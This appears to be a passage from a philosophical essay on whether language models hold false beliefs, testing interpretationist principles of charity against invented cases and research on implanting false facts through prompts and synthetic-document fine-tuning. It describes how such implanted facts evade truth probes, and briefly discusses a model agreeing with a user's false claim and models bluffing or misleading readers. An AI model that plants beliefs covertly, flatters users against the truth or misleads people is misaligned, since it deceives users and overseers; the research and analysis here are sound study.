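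Experiments with false statements in system prompts give some idea of how deep this acceptance is. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used one model to write 20 system prompts for each false fact, designed to be as convincing as possible, and gave Llama 3.3 70B the most effective one. Llama then applied most of the false facts in practical tasks and in reasoning about their indirect consequences. But it often gave them up when a second model argued against them, or when it was instructed to answer according to what it actually believed.

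In a later experiment, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that when Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. A model that writes "the provided facts state" is reporting a claim, so an interpreter has little reason to count that claim among the sentences the model holds true.

### Facts implanted by further training

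Slocum and colleagues compared these prompts with two ways of changing the network itself. One was model editing, which worked poorly. The other, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true. For each fact, they used 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds. Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others concerned recent events before that date. A third group were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The last group were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

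The tests covered how widely the model used each fact, how well the fact survived challenges, and how the network represented it. For example, a model trained on documents that said cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Facts implanted with documents usually affected such tasks and survived a four-turn debate with another model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B with six implanted facts, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently make the model abandon them.

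The facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less secure. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. An interpreter who gave the model only one of these tasks would therefore reach a different conclusion about whether it held the law true, depending on the task.

Standard probes, trained on ordinary true and false statements, usually classified the implanted facts as true, but they did the same for most facts that Slocum and colleagues had only put in the prompt. For a stricter test, researchers used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in it. They trained new probes to separate true statements from false ones and tested them on facts left out of the probes' training. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all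 those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then.

This makes the more plausible implanted facts hard to identify without the earlier version of the model or a record of its training. An interpreter who had neither would find a stable false answer that the model applied widely and defended well. She might take it for a misconception from the original training text, or for a fabrication if she could find no source. Implanted facts arise in much the same way as repeated misconceptions, since the model learns both from documents, but someone wrote the documents behind an implanted fact to make the model accept it.

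Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment makes it harder to distinguish implanted facts from those a model accepts in conversation. They trained a single Qwen3-8B model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a special tag before its document. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

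They also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the network's middle layers while it answered. In the original model, a false fact in the tag produced a strong signal. In the trained model, the signal was as weak as for a true fact. But when a user pushed back, the model gave up the new facts more often than facts implanted individually with documents.

The prompt and the further training are both responsible for this falsehood. If an interpreter removed the tag and asked again, the falsehood should disappear, so the usual test would classify it as one the model had accepted from its prompt. To discover the role of the further training, she would need to compare the model with the original, which was given the same claim in the same place and didn't treat it as its own knowledge.

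## Applying the three variants to the same falsehoods

Knowing where a falsehood came from doesn't settle whether the model believes it. An interpreter who has traced a false statement to a training document, a guess or a user's remark can still attribute the false belief that the words express, attribute a different belief, take the words in an unusual sense, or attribute no belief at all.

The five examples below are invented, including all the numbers. In each, an interpreter asks a post-trained model's default assistant a question in 20 separate conversations. She decides in advance to count a sentence as held true if the model asserts it in at least 14 of them. The model is accurate and consistent on most subjects, so all three variants allow her to attribute some beliefs to it, and the only doubt is whether it believes the particular falsehood. Twenty samples give only a rough estimate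 of how often the model asserts something. A model that asserts a sentence 20 times out of 20 could still have an underlying rate as low as 83%, and 15 out of 20 is compatible with anything from about 51% to 91%.

### The wall and the Moon

In all 20 samples, the model outputs the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. An interpreter who maximizes agreement should check whether another reading of "visible" makes the claim true, such as "visible through a powerful enough telescope". Suppose the model holds true 40 sentences containing the word. On the ordinary reading, only the one about the wall is false, so the score is 0.975. The telescope reading makes that sentence true but 12 others false, such as "Neptune is too faint to be visible in the night sky", and the score falls to 0.7. The interpreter should therefore keep the ordinary reading and attribute the false belief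 to the model.

The model is also right about who built the wall, where it runs and what it is made of, so there is little doubt what its error is about. Siantonas quotes Davidson's remark that the more a believer is right about, "the sharper their errors are".

The belief that the wall is visible from the Moon fits less well with the model's other beliefs. A good human eye can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart. From the Moon, 384,000 km away, those details would be about 110 km apart, yet the model will also give the wall's width as a few metres. Noticing the conflict takes a calculation, and the coherence variant requires a believer to draw only obvious conclusions, so the interpreter can still attribute the belief. She can also ask the model to do the calculation. If it then withdraws its claim about the wall, it has responded to a reason, as a believer should.

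The principle of humanity gives the same result more easily. Many people believe this about the wall because someone told them, and the model learned from their writing.

### A birthday with fourteen answers

When asked for the obscure chemist's birthday, the model gives 14 different dates. The most common appears three times, four others appear twice each, and nine appear once each. No date comes near the threshold, so none is on the interpreter's list.

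She would gain nothing by adding all 14 anyway. At least 13 of them would be false, and any two would contradict each other. It would also be hard to explain why someone who believed the chemist was born on 3 July, and had learned nothing new, would say 15 June when asked again. Under all three variants, she should attribute no belief about the date.

An interpreter who cares about coherence can still attribute credences. The model might have a credence of 0.15 in the most common date and less in each of the others. Those credences could satisfy the laws of probability, and the model's fault would then be stating a date without qualification when it has so little confidence in it. Under the principle of humanity, the model is like the student in the oral exam, who names a likely date without believing it.

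This result depends on pooling the conversations. If each conversation is a separate believer, one of the 20 might answer consistently, saying 3 July, adding that the chemist's birthday fell in summer, and leaving him off a list of people born in winter. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* provides some evidence for treating conversations separately. It reports that the credences it inferred changed meaningfully as models reasoned, so the credence in one conversation can differ from the network's usual one.

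The coherence variant might therefore support attributing to the model a short-lived belief that the date is 3 July. But the model can read its earlier answer in the transcript, and a person who has bluffed also tries to stay consistent. The principle of humanity still favours interpreting the answer as a guess.

### The paper nobody wrote

When asked for a certain botanist's best-known paper, the model gives the title "Moss on Northern Roofs" in 18 of the 20 samples. The botanist is real, but no paper with that title exists. The model's answers to the interpreter's follow-up questions consistently describe a paper that appeared in 1988, surveyed houses in Norway and found more moss on slate than on tile.

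She has to choose these questions carefully, because in the same conversation the model can build on what it has already written. If she starts a new one and asks when "Moss on Northern Roofs" appeared, her question contains the false claim, and the model may be taking it from there. It would be better to start a new conversation and ask whether the botanist has ever worked in Norway, without mentioning the paper. The model's answers may fit the story there too.

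The coherence variant then gives her good reason to attribute the belief that the botanist wrote this paper. Lederman and Mahowald discuss a similar case in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). A user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model says, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. They think attributing that belief to the model can still be useful, because it predicts that the model will also put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model gave radically inconsistent answers about Lu, the attribution would no longer predict much.

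Lederman and Mahowald judge such explanations by how accurate their predictions are, how many different situations they cover and how easily people can work out the predictions. Attributing beliefs to the model that describes the botanist does well on all three. From the claim about a 1988 survey, the interpreter can predict that the model will describe the botanist as active in the 1980s, which she could not work out by hand from the network's weights.

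*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* describes a stricter test. It gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, and asked for 16 different responses to each case. Some responses were probabilities and others were decisions, such as whether to accept a bet. The paper inferred one credence per case from some of the responses and used that credence to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

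None of those cases involved a fabricated fact, but an interpreter could adapt the test. She could ask the model how likely it is that the botanist wrote the paper, and whether to accept a bet that wins two dollars if the botanist wrote it and loses one dollar if not. Anyone whose credence is above a third should accept. If the model gives a probability of 90% but refuses the bet, the interpreter will struggle to find one credence that explains both answers.

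The agreement variant gives a less definite result. The interpreter can't make the model's statements true by reinterpreting the title, because the botanist published no paper in 1988 about lichen on Norwegian roofs. If there were such a paper, she could say that the model had its title wrong and was otherwise mostly right about it. Suppose the model holds 1,000 other sentences true, and 950 of them are. Adding five false ones about the paper lowers the share that are true only from 0.95 to about 0.945. If the variant sets a single overall threshold, she can attribute the false beliefs.

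With separate thresholds, the result depends on how she divides up the subjects. If the paper is its own subject, the model has no beliefs about it, because none of the five sentences about it is true. But if the subject is the botanist, and 12 of 15 other sentences about her are true, then 12 of the 20 sentences are true, which might meet the threshold. The word-by-word rule that Båve rejects would exclude any beliefs that the model expresses with the title.

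The principle of humanity makes this case harder still, because people do misremember who wrote what. If another botanist wrote "Moss on Northern Walls", a reader could easily mix up the two authors and alter the title, and the interpreter could explain the model's error in the same way. So she should look for real papers that the model might have combined.

Suppose she finds none. Guessing wouldn't explain the repetition either, because a person who invented a title in each of 20 interviews, with no memory of the earlier ones, would be unlikely to invent the same one 18 times. A sincere belief would explain it, but she can't explain how a person would have acquired that belief. If she accepts only human explanations, she shouldn't attribute to the model a belief that the paper exists.

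A technical explanation is easier to find. Training might have led the model to assign this title a probability of about 0.9 after a question about this botanist, even though no document contained it, which would explain the repetition. This explanation alone doesn't justify attributing a belief, but the model's other answers also fit the claim. An interpreter who accepts technical explanations and requires beliefs to affect other behaviour can therefore attribute the false belief.

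Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts about Karl, and Chalmers notes that Lewis's approach, unlike Davidson's, is compatible with research on a network's internal mechanisms. This does not necessarily support her, because using mechanisms as evidence of what a model believes is different from accepting a mechanism as an explanation of its error. Lewis could allow mechanisms as evidence and still require the model to reason roughly as we do.

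### A truth withdrawn under pressure

When the user asks neutrally what year a 1991 novel came out, the model answers correctly in 19 of the 20 samples. In another 20 conversations, the user first says that the novel did not come out in 1991, and the model agrees 15 times. Both the claim that the novel came out in 1991 and its denial pass the threshold, but in different conversations.

An interpreter who maximizes agreement can raise the model's score by leaving the denials off her list. She isn't justified in leaving them off just because they are false, since she would then be using charity to choose her evidence. But she has an independent reason to doubt that they are sincere, because the model's answer changed depending on what the user said.

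Consistency alone doesn't settle the matter. A model could believe that the novel came out in 1991 until a user corrected it, and believe the opposite afterwards, without ever contradicting itself. It helps more to ask, as Williams would, whether the change would be a reasonable response to the evidence. Suppose the frequencies of the model's answers match its credences, which is doubtful but makes the calculation possible. Its credence in 1991 is 0.95 before the denial, or odds of 19 to 1, and 0.25 afterwards, or odds of 1 to 3. By Bayes' rule,

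odds after = odds before × P(denial if 1991 is right) / P(denial if 1991 is wrong)

so the user would have to be 57 times as likely to deny the date if it was wrong as if it was right. The publisher's records might deserve that much trust, but a stranger who gives no reason does not. The model looks more reasonable if it still believes the novel came out in 1991 and agrees with the user for some other reason.

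People behave this way too. An employee whose boss gets a date wrong may say "of course" and still put the right date in the catalogue. But people also change their minds when someone contradicts them, so the principle of humanity allows either explanation. Post-training that rewarded agreement would explain why the model agreed, but not whether it changed its belief or only went along with the user.

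Later in the same conversation, the interpreter could ask the model to write a library catalogue entry for the novel. If the model writes 1991, it probably never gave up its belief that the novel came out that year. If it writes another year and leaves the novel out of a list of books from 1991, the user may have changed the model's mind. Without that test, all three variants favour attributing the true belief, though less firmly than they favour attributing the false belief about the wall.

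### Cakes at 450°F

Further training on false documents has led the model to say, in all 20 samples, that cakes should bake at 450°F. It also draws conclusions from this claim. It tells a user whose oven reaches only 400°F that the oven is unsuitable for cakes, and it doesn't suggest a lower temperature to another user whose cake turned out dry at 350°F.

The interpreter could take "cake" to mean a flatbread that bakes at 450°F. But the model also generates statements that cakes contain sugar and eggs and that people put candles on them, so this reading would make more of its statements false than true. To maximize agreement, she therefore attributes the false belief to the model.

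Oddly, though, the score falls the more thoroughly the model uses this belief, because each conclusion the model draws from it may add another false sentence to the list. Under the coherence variant, those same conclusions are strong evidence that the model believes what it says. The evidence would be weaker if the model used the figure when giving advice but marked it wrong when checking a recipe. Slocum and colleagues found a similar inconsistency for an implanted law of gravity.

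The error is easy to explain in human terms. If someone had filled the scholar's sealed library with forged cookery books, she would believe them too. The interpreter doesn't need to know how training changed the weights, and knowing it wouldn't affect the interpreter's conclusion.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Falsehood | Agreement | Coherence | Humanity, human explanations only | Humanity, technical explanations allowed |
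|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wall is visible from the Moon (20 of 20) | False belief | False belief | False belief | False belief |
| The chemist's birthday (14 dates in 20) | No belief about the date | No belief about the date | No belief about the date | No belief about the date |
| The botanist's nonexistent paper (18 of 20) | False belief with an overall threshold; possibly none with separate thresholds | False belief | No belief that the paper exists | False belief, because it affects other answers |
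| The novel did not come out in 1991 (15 of 20, after the user's denial) | Different belief: it came out in 1991 | Different belief: it came out in 1991 | Different belief: it came out in 1991 | Different belief: it came out in 1991 |
| Cakes bake at 450°F (20 of 20) | False belief | False belief | False belief | False belief |

The variants agree about the wall, the birthday and the cakes but disagree about the paper, the only example where the choice between human and technical explanations changes the result. Reinterpreting the words is never the best option, because the model uses "visible" and "cake" in so many other sentences that an unusual reading would make the overall interpretation worse.

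The variants agree for different reasons, so small changes to the examples can make their verdicts differ. If the model stated the false baking temperature but never used it, the interpreter could still explain the error and would still find no interpretation that made what the model said truer, but she would have much less reason, on grounds of coherence, to attribute a belief.

The birthday case could also resemble the paper case if the software always chose the most likely token, because the model might then answer 3 July 20 times out of 20. An interpreter could mistake this weak guess for a firm belief unless she also checked whether the date affected the model's answers to other questions.

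The disagreement over the paper matters more if models gain consistency faster than accuracy. Their fabrications would then vary less between samples, and more would resemble the botanist's paper.

### Whether an invented name refers to anything

"Moss on Northern Roofs" looks like the title of a paper, but no such paper exists. It is therefore unclear whether the title refers to anything, or whether the model can have a belief about what the title names.

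Philosophers disagree even about the names of real people in a model's answers. Saul Kripke argued that someone can refer to Einstein while believing only that he invented the atomic bomb, because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to him. Steffen Koch's *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025) argues that the names models use refer in much the same way. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025) considers it needlessly controversial to apply a causal theory of reference to models.

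*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training can't connect a model to Kripke's chain, because it uses people's sentences only as data about which words follow which. On this view, names in a model's answers work roughly like descriptions. The answers can still be true or false because the designers built the model to give true answers, much as a thermostat's designers built its display to show the right temperature. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no literal meaning, because meaning requires intentions that models can't plausibly have.

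Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although the training text presumably never used it for him. They also propose asking a model to draw a picture with typed characters, name its parts and describe them. Those parts would not have existed before the model drew them.

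These cases are a problem for the view that a language model only passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. Lederman and Mahowald think this view can explain most new sentences. If a model writes "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because each word keeps its meaning from the training text and the model learned from that text to combine words in ways people can understand. The view can't explain a new name in this way, because the name has no earlier meaning to keep.

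Human intentions might give the name its reference, but Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with each proposal:

- The people who rate answers in post-training might supply the intention. But base models can probably do these tasks too.
- The developers might supply it. But one team could build a network as a chatbot and another could build the same network to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the first network's names were meaningful.
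- The user might supply it by asking for a name. But "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random generator had happened to produce the prompt.
- The reader might supply it by learning something from the text. But if frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before wet days, people could learn about the weather from them, and the croak still wouldn't be a word for rain.

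*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives an example in which a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and a bank. An automated message to "Samuel" refers to one of them, even though nobody at the bank has him in mind. That Samuel had given the bank his name on a form. Nobody gave GPT-4 the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the example doesn't explain how the developers' intentions could have made that name refer to him.

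The new names that models introduce are easier to explain if models have intentions. On Kripke's account, anyone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing, and GPT-4 might have intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these cases provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, as interpretationists understand them. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the name would refer to Robespierre if nobody had asked for it. Someone who doubts that it would has less reason to attribute an intention to the model, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the view that the new names are meaningless.

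The botanist's paper is different because the model made it up instead of giving a new name to something real. No chain of speakers leads back to a paper called "Moss on Northern Roofs", and no paper fits the model's description, so the title refers to nothing on either a causal or a descriptive account of reference.

A model could still use the title to express a false belief, as the Vikings did with the name "Odin". The philosopher Bertrand Russell showed how to express such beliefs without assuming that their objects exist. On his analysis, a sentence about "the round square" falsely claims that something is both round and square, and the phrase itself doesn't name an object. Alexius Meinong thought instead that even nonexistent objects have properties.

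The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, leans towards Russell in discussing "Matter of Bourguignon", a court case that a language model made up. A lawyer cited it in a brief, and a real court spent time on it. Russell's analysis also works for the botanist's paper. The model would believe something about the botanist, who exists, namely that she published a paper with a certain title in 1988.

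Suppose the model invents a chemist called Emil Tarnow and says that he came from Graz, trained in Vienna and discovered a yellow dye. Under Wilson's rule, the interpreter looks for the real person who makes as many of these statements true as possible. Siantonas suggests that this makes sense if each assertion works like part of a definition, as though the speaker had said, "Let 'Caesar' refer to whoever conquered Gaul." If one real chemist came from Graz and trained in Vienna, and nobody fitted better, "Emil Tarnow" would refer to him, even if the model had learned nothing about him.

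Grandy would reject this result, because he extended his causal theory of belief to reference. On his view, the name refers to nobody unless the training text mentioned the real chemist and the model garbled his name. The interpreter could still attribute a belief that there was a chemist called Emil Tarnow if the model's other answers supported it.

A model's fluent use of an invented name is poor evidence for such a belief. McGinn, in *Completely Empty Names*, points out that someone can use the name "Hera" without being able to distinguish her from other Greek gods. In that person's speech, the name has a use but no bearer or clear sense.

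### How an interpreter's mistakes show

An interpreter who maximizes agreement may explain away errors that the model really made. McGinn thinks Davidson's method would do this for a brain in a vat. The brain's sentence about a round red thing would mean that an electrode was sending a certain voltage to its visual cortex, and so would be true every time.

Someone interpreting a language model could similarly take "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" to mean that many texts say so. The sentence would then be true, and so would most of the misconceptions the model repeats. She can discover her mistake by showing the model a photograph of the Earth taken from the Moon. The photograph is no reason to withdraw a claim about what many texts say, so if the model withdraws its statement, the statement was probably about the wall.

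She may also attribute errors too quickly, as the physicists did when they first marked some of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong. To find that mistake, she has to check the facts again, because another reading of the words won't reveal it.

An interpreter who uses the coherence variant may give too much weight to a consistent story. Asking more questions about the botanist's paper won't necessarily correct her, because the model may answer them all consistently. She has to search a library catalogue or ask the botanist to learn that the belief is false. She can also test whether the model has the belief at all by giving it the search results and seeing whether it stops mentioning the paper.

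She may also attribute extra beliefs to the model to remove a contradiction. When the model gives 14 birthdays, she could suppose that it is joking in some conversations and using an old calendar in others. But when it gives a fifteenth, she has to make up another excuse that she could not have predicted.

An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity may rely too much on a human comparison. She might dismiss the botanist's paper as a bluff because she would be bluffing in the model's place. People usually stop bluffing when it is penalized, so she could tell the model that it will lose three points for a wrong title and none for saying "I don't know." If it still names the paper, and also accepts bets on the paper's existence, the bluffing explanation looks weaker.

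An interpreter who accepts technical explanations too readily may attribute beliefs that add nothing to those explanations. Lederman and Mahowald cite ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Someone who talked to it for an hour might conclude that it had beliefs, but its stored rules predict its replies, including its mistakes, more accurately than those beliefs would.

Suppose a developer finds that whenever the model half recognizes a scientist's name, it makes up a title from the scientist's field and a likely place. If that rule predicts the model's answers about hundreds of other scientists and about the botanist's career, the interpreter no longer needs the belief to explain those answers. If the rule predicts the title but not the model's later answers about Norway or the 1980s, she still has a reason to attribute the belief to the model.

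## Choosing a variant, or withholding belief altogether

The variants differ over the botanist's nonexistent paper, but under all of them a language model could believe that the paper exists. Some philosophers think language models have no beliefs at all. If they are right, an interpreter doesn't have to choose a variant.

### Indifference to truth

Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Some philosophers argue that language models are bullshitters in this sense, because developers design them to produce convincing text and not to convey facts. They say this holds whether or not a model has intentions, because a model without intentions doesn't intend to tell the truth, and one with intentions would intend what its design suggests, which is to sound like a normal speaker. On a stronger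 version of this claim, the model also tries to mislead people about what it is doing.

These claims are about assertion, not belief. A student who pads an essay with half-remembered names still has many beliefs, such as that the teacher won't check the names. The stronger version even seems to require beliefs, since it is hard to see how anything could try to mislead readers without some belief about what they will think.

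If models are indifferent to truth, the interpreter has less reason to trust her list of the sentences a model holds true, whichever variant she uses. But this refutes none of the variants, because an indifferent speaker can still be mostly right and mostly consistent. The principle of humanity handles indifference most easily, because bluffing is a familiar human behavior, and an interpreter who recognizes it can attribute beliefs about what will sound plausible.

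The argument also fits base models better than post-trained ones, whose developers often reward correct answers. Critics add that it applies to accurate and inaccurate output alike. If a model referees a philosopher's draft article and identifies real flaws, its report is still bullshit on this account, because the model is indifferent to truth even when it is right. The label therefore can't help an interpreter distinguish a useful report from an invented birthday.

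### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words mean nothing unless they are produced with the right intentions. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, meaning the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her statement seems false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. Her intention therefore helped to determine what the word meant.

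They think this applies to all words, because any word could have followed different conventions. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, so something about the speaker has to determine which English she is speaking. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat", even if she formed no deliberate intention.

On their account, language models lack even these modest intentions. The software that divides text into tokens gives "bat" the same number in both senses, and nothing indicates to the network that its numbers stand for words rather than amino acids. If a model writes "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," there is no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

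The point about tokens is weaker than it looks. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a network starts with the same vector for a word each time, but every layer then updates it with information from the words before it. So the vector for "bat" will be different after "cricket" than after "cave", and that difference could separate the word's two meanings as Sita's two concepts do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But so does the activity in Sita's brain, and principles of charity exist to choose among such interpretations.

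Even if a model's words are meaningless, it could still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a man who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud phonetically. It is an open question whether the sentences mean anything when he says them, but he certainly has beliefs.

The argument is strongest against the agreement and coherence variants, because meaningless sentences can't be true or contradict one another. If a model repairs programs and books restaurants, an interpreter who follows Lewis can look for beliefs and desires that make sense of those actions before asking what its words mean. The principle of humanity and Williams's rationality maximization both allow this. If she succeeds, she will probably have found intentions as well, which would undermine the claim that the model has none.

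### Hallucination and propositions

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that models hallucinate because they have no proper way to represent propositions, the things that are true or false. Mácha wants each proposition to have its own unit, which developers could find and change without disturbing the rest. Current models don't store facts like this. For example, when De Cao and colleagues (2021) changed a model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek", the model became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

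That is a defect, but requiring separate units is too strict a test for belief. Nobody has found a separate unit in Kurt's brain for each thing he believes. Davidson held that a belief gets its content from its connections with many others, so he would not expect beliefs to be stored independently. Mácha also accepts that models represent simple propositions in a form spread over many vectors, so the complaint is only about how models represent them.

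Goldstein and Levinstein describe better evidence that a network can represent how things are. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then use probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered those activations to represent a different position, the model's moves changed to suit it. Later work suggests that the model chooses moves partly with many narrow rules, so its grasp of the game may be piecemeal. But its activations can represent the board correctly or incorrectly, and they affect which moves it makes.

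Mácha also uses Davidson's massive-error argument against models, claiming that their outputs are too often false and inconsistent for charity to apply. This would defeat the agreement and coherence variants, though not necessarily the principle of humanity, which allows for many errors if an interpreter can explain them. But the premise is doubtful for the strongest models, which now get more than 95% of some very hard physics problems right and are even more reliable on common knowledge. Mácha's description may still fit a weak model, or a strong one on an obscure subject. But hallucinations about minor chemists don't amount to massive error, just as a person's bad guesses in a quiz don't.

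Mácha also argues that people make mistakes within a system of beliefs they can use to justify what they say, whereas a model's true and false statements come from one statistical process. But accurate perceptions and optical illusions come from one visual system too. It matters more whether the model can use other things it holds true to correct a mistake, as it does if it claims the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, then works out how small the wall would look from there and withdraws the claim.

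### Attributing too much

DeVita (2026) objects to interpretationism itself in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. People evolved to work out each other's mental states, and DeVita thinks this ability misfires when a machine produces fluent text. If a system had beliefs and desires just because we could explain its behaviour with them, the chess computer Deep Blue would know how to play chess and a robot vacuum cleaner would want to clean the flat.

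If the objection succeeds, we can't use any variant to determine whether a system has beliefs, although each might still help us describe it. But an interpretationist can require more than a fit with the behaviour already observed. In Chalmers's definition, which DeVita quotes, the interpretation must also help to predict further behaviour "in a wide range of cases". If we say that the vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor, we can predict that it will go round a chair and return to a dirty patch, but we can predict the same things from a short description of its program. The vacuum cleaner doesn't try other ways to get the floor clean, such as using a broom when its battery dies.

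A coding agent, a language model that can edit and run programs, does much more. If it believes that a program is failing because of a missing file, it may search for the file, write a new one or change the program so that the file is no longer needed. The belief helps predict each of these actions. The difference is one of degree, as Goldstein and Levinstein say when they compare language models with robot vacuum cleaners. Interpretationists can accept this because the standards for attributing belief have always been vague.

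DeVita proposes describing models without psychological terms. The term "B-state" replaces "belief" and describes a system that receives a query, consults its stored information, and produces an output with a certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids suggesting that the system has feelings or a brain. But an interpreter still has to decide what an output such as "The sky is blue" means before she can say which proposition the certainty applies to, and she will need some principle of charity to do that. The certainty also looks very much like a credence.

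DeVita also rejects Chalmers's quasi-beliefs, because explanations that use them are psychological in name only and might miss states that have no human counterpart. The worry about missing such states applies most strongly to the principle of humanity, since an interpreter who looks for minds like her own may overlook other kinds of mind.

### Davidson's shared world

From "Rational Animals" (1982) onwards, Davidson required more for belief than a good interpretation. He argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has communicated with another creature about a world they share. He compared this to surveying. Someone fixed to one spot can tell the direction of a distant object but not its distance. Two people in different places can each draw a line towards it and locate it where the lines cross.

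Kurt's "Es regnet" has a line of causes that includes the clouds, the falling drops, the light reaching his eyes and the activity in his optic nerves. Nothing about Kurt alone seems to settle which of these he is talking about. If another person also responds to the rain, and she and Kurt respond to each other, their lines of causes cross at the rain. Davidson also thought that having a belief requires understanding that it could be false, and that people get this understanding only by communicating.

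The requirement is separate from all three variants, so a system that fails it would have no beliefs under any of them. A base model that has only been through training has never communicated with anyone. A text-only chatbot communicates with its user but can't see the rain the user sees.

A language model is in a position like the octopus's in a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. The octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands until it can imitate one of the people who use it. Then the other person invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't understand the description, because it has never had contact with the things on the islands. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure. They suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what causes the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see.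 They also point out that representing something doesn't always require being affected by it. For example, a barometer represents a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

Davidson would probably still say that the octopus lacks a shared world, because listening in isn't communicating. A coding agent more plausibly shares a world with its user. Suppose they both have a program open, and a test fails. The user writes that the program can't find a file, and the agent looks in the folder and replies that the user misspelled the file's name. They are responding to the same file and to each other. Files seem to qualify as part of a shared world as much as rain does.

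People can also talk about Caesar, whom they have never met, but they first learned to talk about things around them. Models learn in the opposite order, training on billions of sentences about all kinds of things before they share any task with people. It is unclear from Davidson's argument whether the order matters.

The requirement can also be doubted for people, because it implies that someone who grew up alone on an island would have no beliefs, even about where to find fresh water. An interpretationist could explain her daily walk to the stream by attributing such a belief to her, and may reasonably prefer to give up the requirement.

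### Whether models act stably enough

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world, but less sure that the models have beliefs. On an interpretationist view, beliefs and desires require each other, because what someone believes is evident in what she does to get what she wants. A model could represent Paris as the capital of France and still behave too haphazardly to count as believing it.

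Having no body isn't a serious obstacle to having beliefs. A person who could only send and receive text would still have them, and Goldstein and Levinstein think text allows enough different actions. Mei and colleagues had older versions of ChatGPT play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. One version offered more if it had previously played the other role. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they make plans, carry them out over many steps and revise them when something fails.

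Goldstein and Levinstein name three reasons to hesitate even about coding agents:

- An agent's goals come from the user's instructions. But so do many of an employee's goals at work, and she still needs beliefs to pursue them.
- Agents often start each session with no memory of earlier ones. But a person who can't form lasting memories can still believe, for the length of a conversation, that it is raining.
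- An agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of tendencies, some from its training text, some from post-training and some from its prompt, with no clear order of priority. This is the most troubling of the three, because a patchwork may not add up to a set of desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in wording changes what a model says, its behaviour is hard to explain by any lasting goal. Instability also threatens all three variants, since an answer that varies this much never gets onto the list of sentences the model holds true. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may be a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or a model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it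 doesn't believe to achieve it.

Both replies can explain too much. If an interpreter can posit a new agent whenever an answer changes, no amount of inconsistency will count against belief. She should therefore decide in advance to treat one conversation as one agent, then check for consistency within it. If she can also call any awkward answer insincere, she can keep attributing whatever beliefs she likes to the model. A hidden goal is a useful explanation only if it predicts which answers will change. For example, if the model's goal is to please the user, its answers should change with what the user hopes to hear, not with the number of blank lines in the question.

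A related argument draws on Grace Helton's view that someone believes something only if she ought to give it up when she has strong evidence against it. Helton also holds that no one can be obliged to do what she is unable to do. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. If a user shows a model a biographical dictionary, it can stop saying that the chemist was born in 1902, although it may give the next user that date again. On Helton's view, the model could have beliefs that last for a conversation, but whatever its weights store would not count as belief.

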